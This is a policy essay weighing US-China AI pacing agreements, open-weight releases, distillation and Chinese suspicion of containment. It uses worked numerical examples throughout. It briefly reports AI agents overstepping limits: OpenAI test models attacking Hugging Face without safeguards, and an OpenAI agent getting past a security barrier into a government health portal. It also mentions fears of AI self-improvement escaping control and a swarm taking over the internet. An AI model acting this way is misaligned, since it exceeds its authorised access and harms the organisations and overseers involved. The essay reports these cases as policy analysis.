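Hugging Face did not at first know whose AI agents had attacked it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the attack came from OpenAI's tests of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and that the research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the models were running without the cyber safeguards it uses in its products. Keeping the weights secret did not prevent this attack, because it came from the developer's own tests.

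The incident is weaker evidence that open weights favour defenders overall. GLM-5.2 was useful because it was private and didn't refuse, and attackers value both qualities too. Closed developers can also make exceptions for defenders they trust, and The Record reports that OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters. But a defender needs such an arrangement before an attack, and many small organisations won't have one. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

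Academic researchers have a similar problem. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, who studies computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people working on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that restrictions on American developers would keep comparable models away from malicious people elsewhere. That is a good objection to rules that only one country adopts, but a weaker one to an agreement that also covers China.

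Amodei thinks attackers may gain at least as much as defenders. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, he opposed a ban on open-weight models but worried about biological weapons. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence such as a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Amodei's company competes with open-weight developers, but that doesn't determine whether his argument is correct.

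In cybersecurity, the outcome depends more on how fast defenders act. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, which puts organisations that are slow to install fixes at risk. AISI sees the four-to-seven-month lag it measured in July as time to prepare, since defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before open models catch up. Large technology companies can probably use that time well, but a hospital with old software may not be able to.

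The balance between attackers and defenders therefore seems to differ by field, and data filtering suits that difference fairly well. It works best on broad scientific fields such as virology, where attackers appear to have the larger advantage, and is least suited to hacking, where defenders can make good use of an open model.

### Control before release

A company that publishes its weights has to do nearly all of its safety work before release. Tse and colleagues accept this in their guide and recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and suspending its release if it crosses a "red line", such as a serious biological or cyber threat. Z.ai helped write the guide, so at least one leading Chinese developer seems to agree with the principle, although the guide isn't law.

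Testers also need to find out what a skilled team could turn an open-weight model into, as well as how it behaves when released, because other people can alter it. Few developers have published such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported them before release. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models it tested, and it said its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

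Developers can gain some time by releasing a model in stages. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened it to more users through its service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.ai could still have monitored users or withdrawn the model. Moonshot creates a similar interval for commercial reasons by selling a model before publishing it, and the two governments published their Kimi K3 results during such an interval. But the interval improves safety only if the developer is willing to delay or cancel the release when the results are bad.

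A treaty would affect American and Chinese companies similarly only if most of its requirements applied before release. The safety tests proposed by Amodei and in Just Security, for both open and closed models, would also apply before release. If an open-weight model failed such a test, its developer would have to withhold it until the problem was fixed in the weights themselves, which no current method does reliably.

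## What a pacing agreement would cost the leader and the follower

A pacing agreement would limit how fast developers may build, whereas a testing rule would limit what they may publish. Americans wrote the best-known pacing proposals of 2026, and several of these would keep the United States ahead, which gives China an obvious reason to refuse them.

### What the proposals ask of China

On 28 July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of leading American AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it had more than 1,200 signatures a day later, and it eventually had more than 1,300. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand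 or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because no company can safely do so alone while its rivals carry on. They didn't ask any company to slow down. China's part would be to join the international effort, and it would give up little by doing so.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, setting out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

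In passages quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), Amodei argued that any slowdown in democracies should be "limited by the lead" their companies hold over China. If American companies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily. To protect the lead, he favoured ending sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and acting against unauthorised distillation.

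In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He devoted much of the essay to American law, including a proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. He also backed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's answer to people who fear that China would race ahead is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In December, Amodei told an interviewer that a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major powers joined, but he doubted that it would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown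 Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explained that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested setting such limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The limits would hold only if Chinese developers accepted them too.

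The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to turn the July statement into policy. Its plan would have the government identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Past the threshold, companies would have an incentive to move chips and staff to other work, such as new applications or research on making automation safer. Under the plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Seven of IFP's 23 recommendations would extend the American lead, for example through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Only one recommendation deals directly with China. It would have the two governments use their official dialogue to draw up joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

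The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published ten days before Bessent and He met in New York, recommended that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. China would give up little by doing this, as with the July statement. It would give up far more under Amodei's plan, because it would have to slow down while the United States kept the chip controls.

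### When a state would accept

A simple inequality shows why an agreement can suit one country and not another. A state accepts if

R + C > K + uD

R is the value of the lower risk, C is the value of any concessions the state receives, and K is what the state loses by complying. D is what it would lose if the other side cheated without being caught, and u is the chance of such undetected cheating. Refusing the agreement has a value of zero.

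Suppose, using invented numbers, that R is 5, C is 0, u is 0.5 and D is 6. The expected loss from cheating is then 0.5 × 6 = 3. A state with a K of 1 accepts, because it gains 5 and loses 4. A state with a K of 3 refuses, because it would lose 6, even though it fears AI just as much. It would accept if better checks cut u to 0.2, which would reduce its total loss to 4.2, or if concessions worth 2 raised its gain to 7.

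If an agreement restricted the release of open-weight models, China would lose foreign users and goodwill in developing countries, while the United States would lose much less. China would lose less under an agreement that limited only the speed of development, because developers could still publish whatever they had built. But if that limit also kept China in second place, that would be a further loss for China.

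In the example, the state with the low K gains only 1 from the agreement, so it can't give up more than 1 in concessions, and the other state needs concessions worth more than 1 to accept. A deal therefore needs a concession that is worth more to China than the United States loses by making it. Looser chip controls may not meet that condition, since Amodei and IFP both rely on the controls to protect the American lead. Better checks would help both states. With u at 0.2, one state's gain rises from 1 to 2.8, and the other's loss of 1 becomes a gain of 0.8, though inspections would add something to K.

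People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about R. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. IFP is less certain, though it found some support for the claim that companies are close to automating their own research. The length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled about every seven months, and in a simple forecast by the research organisation METR, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. IFP also judged that the case for severe risks, and for pacing as the right response, rests more on qualitative argument than on measurement.

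Public opinion may give American politicians another reason to value a slower pace. In a recent poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

D probably also differs between the two countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and Epoch AI's figures imply about seven times. With that much hardware, American companies could pull far ahead if they cheated, while Chinese companies that cheated would gain ground more slowly. American developers also keep strong models unreleased, so cheating might be harder for China to notice.

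Amodei would put the American D high too, because he expects a Chinese lead to bring military dominance. Bauschard (2026) replies in *The Race to What?* that a lead matters militarily only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter. Drones also need factories, minerals and supply chains, which a better model doesn't provide by itself. That is a good reason to doubt that a few months' lead would decide a war. An advantage in cyberattacks could take effect much faster, though, because it needs no new factories.

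The inequality leaves out any penalty for refusing a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) proposes adding one. Salib and Goldstein expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently second, so they want Washington to be ready to threaten to "throttle" China if it won't agree to a mutual slowdown. A threatened loss of 2 changes the calculation as much as a concession worth 2. But the threat works only if China believes that signing would prevent the throttling. If Washington plans to keep its export controls whatever China does, as Amodei recommends, those controls give China no reason to sign.

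An unconditional American slowdown would also weaken China's reasons to sign. If the slowdown alone gave China 2 of the 5 units of R, signing would add only 3, and even a state with a K of 1 would refuse.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed, Lifland would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China. This partly answers the objection that pausing first would remove China's reason to negotiate, because China could not count on the pause continuing if it refused a deal.

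### The arithmetic of slowing down

Suppose China is six months behind the United States and both countries advance at the same speed. If one unit is a month's progress at that speed, the gap is six units.

If both countries halve their speed, China needs twelve months to reach the present American level. The United States gains another six units in that time, so the gap in ability stays the same, but China's lag in time doubles from six months to twelve. If only the United States halves its speed, China gains half a unit on it each month and catches up in twelve months.

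| Arrangement | US speed | Chinese speed | China reaches the present US level | China draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 1 | 6 months | never |
| Both halve their speed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | never |
| Only the US halves its speed | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Only the US stops | 0 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |

The United States could also slow down less and for longer. At 90% of its present speed, it would lose only a tenth of a unit a month, and China would need five years to catch up. But in all three one-sided cases, the United States can give up only six months of progress before it loses first place, because a country that slows down alone can't gain more time than the length of its lead.

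The best Chinese open-weight models are only three to four months behind released American models on general ability, though the gap to unreleased ones is probably longer. Amodei wants more time than a three-to-four-month lead allows. He thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well.

In May 2026, Amodei's company, Anthropic, argued that democracies must lead in AI and sketched two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington closes loopholes in its controls on chips and cloud computing and cracks down on distillation, and the American lead grows to between 12 and 24 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. That is about as much time as Amodei hopes to gain, but it would come from holding China back.

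The proposed waiting period could quickly use up a short lead. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days, assuming the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every model improvement, however small. In its median estimates, the rule delayed full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If China didn't wait as well, the two-month delay would use up at least half of a lead of three to four months, and the longer delay could use up all of it. These medians come from wide ranges, so they are only a rough guide.

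Anthropic's measures are smaller. It has committed to trying a 14-day wait, which by the same model would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if kept in place throughout. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this delay. The United States can take steps of this size without China. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require international coordination.

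The calculation assumes steady progress. If AI takes over more of its own development, the first country to reach that point could speed up, and a six-month lead could become a much larger gap in ability. Slowing down first would then be riskier.

### What counts as an equal limit

The same pacing rule can affect the United States and China very differently. If both countries halve their speed of AI development, China stays behind. Under a common ceiling, the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait. If the two countries set that ceiling at the present American level, China would catch up in six months.

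A limit on the computing power used for AI research could restrict both countries or only the leader, depending on how it is set. Lifland prefers such limits to rules based on a model's abilities. Suppose the United States uses ten units of computing power and China uses one. If each country had to halve its use, the United States would use five units and China half a unit, so the ratio would stay the same. A limit of one unit each would cut American use by 90% and wouldn't affect China.

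A ceiling seems the most promising of these for an agreement. It would let China catch up, which would meet Salib and Goldstein's objection. China couldn't then overtake the United States without cheating, which would meet part of Amodei's objection. But Anthropic wants democracies to stay ahead, so it would probably still object to letting China draw level.

The OpenAI proposal resembles a ceiling that rises over time. At each rise, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough, which would be a problem for open-weight developers because no current method reliably protects a model whose weights anyone can alter. Chinese companies could catch up with American ones at the first ceiling, but could then pass it only by keeping their next models closed. China's stake in open releases would then raise K after all, even though the rule limits ability and doesn't mention publication.

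IFP's version might avoid this problem. It would limit the riskiest automated research inside companies and encourage them to spread existing AI more widely, which open-weight developers already do. China could accept such a limit without giving up open releases, unless its thresholds also covered what companies publish.

### A follower that learns from the leader

The table doesn't account for distillation, which makes Chinese progress partly dependent on American progress. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says Chinese companies keep up mainly through distillation and access to American computing power, which they get from smuggled chips and foreign data centres.

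Suppose half of China's speed comes from its own work and half from copying American models. If the United States halves its speed, the half that depends on copying also halves, and China's total speed falls from 1 to 0.75. China then gains a quarter of a unit a month instead of half a unit, and needs 24 months to catch up instead of 12. Closing the last part of the gap would probably take longer still, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. The true share of China's progress that comes from copying is unknown, but the more Chinese companies depend on distillation, the less of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down.

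If the United States also stops distillation, China's speed in the same example falls to 0.5 and the gap stays at six units. The result is the same as if both countries had agreed to halve their speed, but it doesn't require China's consent. This may be why Amodei combines pacing with limits on distillation. Shultz objects that distillation is a commercial concern and not a threat to national security. It is clearly commercial, but it also affects how long the United States can slow down alone.

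Distillation probably can't be stopped completely, and Chinese companies could respond by putting more money into their own research. They would then depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would slow them less.

A long American lead might also provoke a crisis. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, on how Beijing might respond if it thought American companies were close to AI that matches people at most tasks. Beijing could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

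Under Amodei's proposal, an American company would have to wait two or three months before using a new model to improve the next one. If it sold the model during that time, a Chinese company with a fraudulent account could start learning from it immediately. To prevent this, the American company would have to delay sales too, which would make the wait much more expensive.

### Countries outside the agreement

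An agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't bind anyone else. If Chinese developers kept publishing their weights, a company in a third country could download the newest Chinese model and build on it. In the example, the company would then be six units behind the United States, however far behind it had been before. It could also distil from the model on its own machines, so no developer could stop it by closing its account.

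How far an outside company could go would depend on its own speed. Suppose the United States and China have both halved their speeds. At a speed of 0.25, the company would fall behind China, catch up by downloading the next release, and never get ahead. At 0.75, it would pass China immediately and draw level with the United States in 24 months.

Open weights would therefore bring outsiders up to the follower's level, but outsiders would need chips and skilled staff to pass it. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 18% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. That is more than China's share, but it is split among many countries, so probably none could outpace China today. The risk of outsiders passing the follower grows as the agreement gets stricter. If the two countries slowed by half, outsiders would have to beat half of today's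 speed, and if they stopped, any progress would be enough.

American models can spread too. People in third countries can pay to use a closed model and try to distil from it, but the developer can watch for this and block them. American companies will add to the spread as they publish stronger open-weight models, such as Amazon's Ergo. A rule that covered only Chinese releases would not limit this.

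IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated research and ways to verify compliance. This cooperation could eventually include some of the countries best able to use the weights, though guidelines alone wouldn't stop a company that wanted to go faster.

This leak makes a pacing agreement less valuable to both sides, because dangerous abilities can still spread or advance elsewhere. If it lowered R from 5 to 3.5 and u stayed at 0.5, even a state with a K of 1 would refuse, since it would lose 4. If the agreement banned open releases to stop the leak, R might return to 5, but China's K could rise to 3, and China would refuse that version too. The outcome depends on how much outsiders could do with the weights. If they could do little, R might fall only to 4.5, and both countries could accept a slower pace while Chinese developers kept publishing.

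## Why Beijing may read a safety proposal as containment

Whether China accepts a slower pace also depends on why it thinks Americans are asking for one. Many Chinese commentators believe some American safety proposals are a form of *containment*, a policy of holding back a rival's development. A government that believes this will expect more demands after it signs, so it may refuse terms it would otherwise accept.

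### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials have been more careful than Chinese newspapers. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about it. He warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In the remarks Xinhua reported, Guo didn't mention containment or say whether AI should slow down.

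After the Washington summit, Guo said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI (CGTN's *China says it is willing to maintain communication with US on AI*, 2026). China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, went further in an interview with *Newsweek*. He urged Americans not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI, but also said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). His mention of "brakes" suggests that Beijing may not see every slowdown as a trap, though he didn't explain what the brakes would be.

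In July, Xi said he wanted AI to stay under human control, but he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, takes this to mean that Beijing fears AI safety could be used to justify restrictions, as national security already has been.

One official comment was harsher, but it may have been aimed at the US government rather than Amodei. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry had called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan cited a Global Times report, but a summary of that report, *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), links the ministry's comments to American accusations of distillation.

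### State media and the experts they quote

Before the September talks, the social media account Yuyuan Tantian carried a warning that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to Thorbecke. The account is affiliated with the state broadcaster, CCTV, and foreign analysts often read it for hints of official thinking.

Yuyuan Tantian's tone was warmer after the summit. *Picking the "Low-Hanging Fruit" of China–US AI Cooperation* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026), published on 1 October, drew on interviews with AI researchers and policy specialists from both countries. The account listed the incident channel and keeping AI from terrorists as "low-hanging fruit", and thought cooperation more likely than it had been a few months earlier. It still complained that Western AI safety circles include very few Chinese people, even though China comes up in most of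 their discussions. It warned that rules written mainly by Americans would win little acceptance elsewhere, and wanted China and the United States to define serious risks together.

A Chinese researcher described a translation problem that may worsen Beijing's suspicion of safety proposals. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". The US government has justified its chip controls on grounds of national security, so in Chinese an offer of talks on AI safety uses the same word as the justification for those controls.

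*Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, has been the most hostile. In a commentary of 13 September 2026, *Targeting China's AI! America's "Tech Right" Serves Up a Cold War Script*, which *Beijing Daily* reposted, it accused Amodei of wanting to choke China first, to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. That is roughly the order of events in Amodei's plan. The newspaper also claimed that the plan's real purpose was to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of AI governance, but it acknowledged that loss of control over AI is a danger to all of humanity.

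Experts in Global Times objected to Amodei on several grounds. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to cut off its chip supply. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models, which are cheaper. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that established companies can afford testing and outside audits but newcomers can't.

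Liu's point is fair regardless of anyone's motives. But the large Chinese developers would probably worry less about the cost of testing than about failing a test and having to withhold the weights.

Some of the other arguments are weaker. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), experts claimed that American executives who want a slowdown and American officials who oppose one share the aim of containing China. If both positions are evidence of containment, no American position could be evidence against it. Global Times also chooses which experts to quote, and none in these articles defended Amodei, so the articles are a poor guide to how divided Chinese opinion is.

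### Other Chinese views

Huang Jingyang, an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, thinks the fear of AI is sincere. In *Takaichi's Rebuff to Trump* (2026), an interview from a Chinese journal republished by the news site Huxiu, Huang said that Amodei and Altman have long believed that AI is dangerous and hard to control. He said they believe that people like themselves, with both technical skill and good morals, should be the first to have the most advanced AI. The interview presents the slowdown as a contest over who gets to define AI safety. It forecasts that cooperation between the two countries will stay voluntary, because strict limits are hard to check and would intrude on each country's control of its own technology.

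The columnist Li Yuhua compared the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. Li argued in *Behind America's AI Slowdown Debate, Another "Hongmen Banquet" for China* (2026) that China would lose whether or not it accepted. If China joined a common slowdown, American standards for testing models and monitoring computing power could become the international rules and limit how fast it caught up. If it stayed out, Americans would accuse it of shirking responsibility for AI safety.

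Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected a slowdown for a different reason. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. Someone with this view might reject a pacing agreement even if a country that Beijing trusted completely proposed it.

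### The evidence for containment

The chip controls are older than the current safety proposals, and American officials have been open about their purpose. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and some other technologies. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The government's stated concern was military use, but the same chips train commercial models, so the controls hold back commercial AI as well.

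Trump's officials have also ranked keeping the lead over China above safety. In the summer of 2026 Bessent said the biggest AI risk facing the United States was that China might get ahead, rather than safety or unemployment. Hu Dingkun, a writer for China's official *Science and Technology Daily*, cited the remark in *Who Is the Real "Supervillain" of Global AI?* (2026) as evidence that Washington wants an excuse to suppress Chinese AI.

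Hu's other main example was a Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 that placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred all foreign organisations and citizens from using them. Washington later restored foreigners' access to Fable 5, but accounts differ on Mythos 5. At the end of June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the US government had vetted. Hu argued that the government was using safety as an excuse to keep the best tools for Americans. He also cited a *Financial Times* report that the US National Security Agency was working with Anthropic to use a Mythos model in cyberattacks.

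The June order is weak evidence of a plan aimed at China, because it shut out America's allies as well. Anthropic and OpenAI already restricted access from China, so the order probably made less difference there than in London or Tokyo. But it showed that Washington can cut foreigners off from a closed model quickly. That gives other governments a reason to prefer open weights, which nobody can withdraw, and China a reason to resist any rule against publishing them.

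The distillation dispute is harder to judge. According to *The Americans Are Truly Anxious* (Hu Xijin, 2026), the three US agencies that accused six Chinese firms on 8 September described copying as central to the firms' success. China's Foreign Ministry replied that Chinese AI was the product of self-reliance. Hu, a former editor of Global Times, argued that Europe and Japan can buy the best chips and use every American model, yet have built nothing as competitive as China's models. This is a good argument that copying alone isn't enough to produce a strong model, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies didn't copy or that copying didn't help them.

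Chinese commentators have in turn accused Americans of distilling Chinese models, for example in the China Daily editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026). The cases differ somewhat because some Chinese developers allow distillation. DeepSeek's licence for R1, for instance, expressly permits it, whereas Anthropic says that Chinese firms used fraudulent accounts to get around its rules.

An American demand to stop distillation could be motivated by safety or containment, which makes the talks harder. A copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, which is a real safety concern. Stopping the copying would also slow China down and protect American companies' revenue. According to Hu Xijin, on the same day the agencies made their accusation, a deputy director of the CIA called private Chinese AI companies legitimate targets for spying. Beijing would probably remember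 that if Washington later asked to inspect those companies in the name of safety. Hu wants China to answer any American sanctions in kind.

The clearest evidence for this reading comes from Americans who favour pacing. Amodei stated openly that his proposed measures on chips and distillation would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", and Global Times quoted the passage. IFP's plan also combined pacing with tighter chip controls.

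Some of the other evidence is less relevant. In *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), People's Daily Online cited a *Wired* report on Build American AI, a group that spread fear of China along with favourable messages about AI. The group has links to a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman. This supports the suspicion that American companies use China as an excuse, but the group was promoting AI rather than trying to slow it down.

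### Replies to the containment reading

Amodei says the American lead makes a slowdown possible. Someone who sincerely feared both AI and the Chinese government could therefore want both pacing and chip controls. That answers the charge that safety is only a pretext, but it gives Beijing little reason to agree, because the plan would keep China behind even if the safety concerns were sincere.

Amodei's plan would also restrict American companies before any deal with China. Global Times doubts that the companies mean it. It pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion and had promised Amazon more than $100 billion for computing over ten years, and that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September. These facts show that both companies expect to keep growing, which they could do even at a somewhat slower pace. But outsiders can't easily check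 how fast either company would have moved otherwise, so a sceptic has little reason to count the slowdown as a sacrifice.

The US government's reaction is better evidence against a coordinated plan. The day after Amodei's first essay, Trump played down calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium two days later. If the slowdown were an American trap for China, the president would probably not argue against it. The chip controls are government policy, while the best-known pacing proposals come from companies, their employees and think tanks. Several of these proposals, such as the employees' statement in July, included a request for international cooperation but not for tighter chip controls.

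Chinese institutions also warn that people could lose control of AI. Castillo and Chan reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. On 5 October, CCTV published the text of a current affairs programme, *World Weekly: A "Turning Point" for China–US AI?* (2026), about AI agents that overstep their limits. It described how, in June, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data had found a way past a security barrier and entered a government health portal. Thorbecke cites a finding by Concordia AI that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

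Sometimes suspicion of American motives and concern about AI safety appear in the same article. The headline of He Yi's *"AI Must Slow Down" Is an American Plot* (2026), published by China's state broadcaster, warns readers to be on guard. The article asks whether the companies want to hold back competitors, but also notes that *The Atlantic* had cautioned against dismissing Amodei's warning as a business strategy. After listing several incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, it concludes that AI safety is already a problem.

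Xiao Qian, who attributed commercial motives to Amodei in Global Times, told Yuyuan Tantian that the incident channel and measures against misuse were in China's interest. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University dismissed the distillation charge as prejudice, but said that China should face up to the security risks of open source and limit them through rules and cooperation (Suo, *Former US Defence Official Hypes "China AI Threat"*, 2026). Both objected to particular proposals or accusations, and neither seems to regard AI safety itself as an American trick, so the contents of a proposal can probably affect how Beijing reads it.

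### How a proposal can change a suspicious reader's mind

Suppose a Chinese official thinks an American proposal is equally likely to be aimed at containing China or motivated mainly by concern about safety. The official can learn something about the motive from the terms, because some terms are more likely under one motive than the other.

As a made-up example, suppose an official in Beijing sees 100 safety proposals, 50 meant to contain China and 50 meant to improve safety. If 80% of the containment proposals and 40% of the safety ones are tied to chip controls, that makes 40 and 20 proposals, so 40 of the 60 tied to chip controls are meant as containment. When the official sees that a proposal is tied to chip controls, the probability that it is meant as containment rises from 50% to 67%.

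Now suppose that a proposal would burden its own side first, for example by limiting American companies before asking anything of China. Suppose also that authors who want containment offer such terms 20% of the time and authors who want safety do so 60% of the time. That gives 10 proposals from the first group and 30 from the second, so the probability that such a proposal is meant as containment falls to 25%.

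| Terms of the proposal | Likelihood if the aim is containment | Likelihood if the aim is safety | Suspicion, starting from 50% | Suspicion, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to chip controls | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% | 89% |
| Costs the proposer first | 0.2 | 0.6 | 25% | 57% |

The last column is for an official who starts out 80% sure that the American aim is containment, perhaps after years of chip controls. Even after an American offer that includes a substantial concession, this official still thinks containment is more likely than not. A second offer of the same kind, if it was independent of the first, would lower the official's estimate to 31%.

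The result depends heavily on how likely people who sincerely fear AI are to also want chip controls. The example uses a probability of 0.4. An official who accepted Amodei's explanation might use 0.7, and a proposal tied to chip controls would then raise the official's suspicion only from 50% to 53%. Chinese readers who find the combination contradictory, as Xiang does, would use a much lower number.

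Amodei's plan has both features. If the official treats them as separate clues, the probability is 40%, slightly below where it started. But Amodei would let democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows. An official who decided that this wasn't a real sacrifice would ignore the second clue and stay at 67%.

This suspicion can decide whether China signs. In the earlier example, a state that loses 3 by complying still comes out ahead by 0.8, and so accepts, if better checks make undetected cheating unlikely. Suppose it would lose another 2 if the other side really wanted containment, because more demands would follow. If the state thinks there is a 25% chance of this, its expected extra loss is 0.5 and it still accepts. At 67%, the expected extra loss is about 1.3, which is more than the 0.8 gain, so it refuses the same deal.

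The incident channel fits this pattern. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip controls out of its proposal, and the two countries agreed on a channel five days later. This is only weak evidence, though, because the channel required so little of China that even a very suspicious government could have accepted it.

### The Baruch Plan

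The United States faced a similar suspicion in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every uranium mine and every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would send inspectors into all countries, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had only once the system was working.

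Moscow saw this as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the Americans still had their weapons, and it would have lost its veto in an organisation where the United States had far more allies. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with countries banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks first. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

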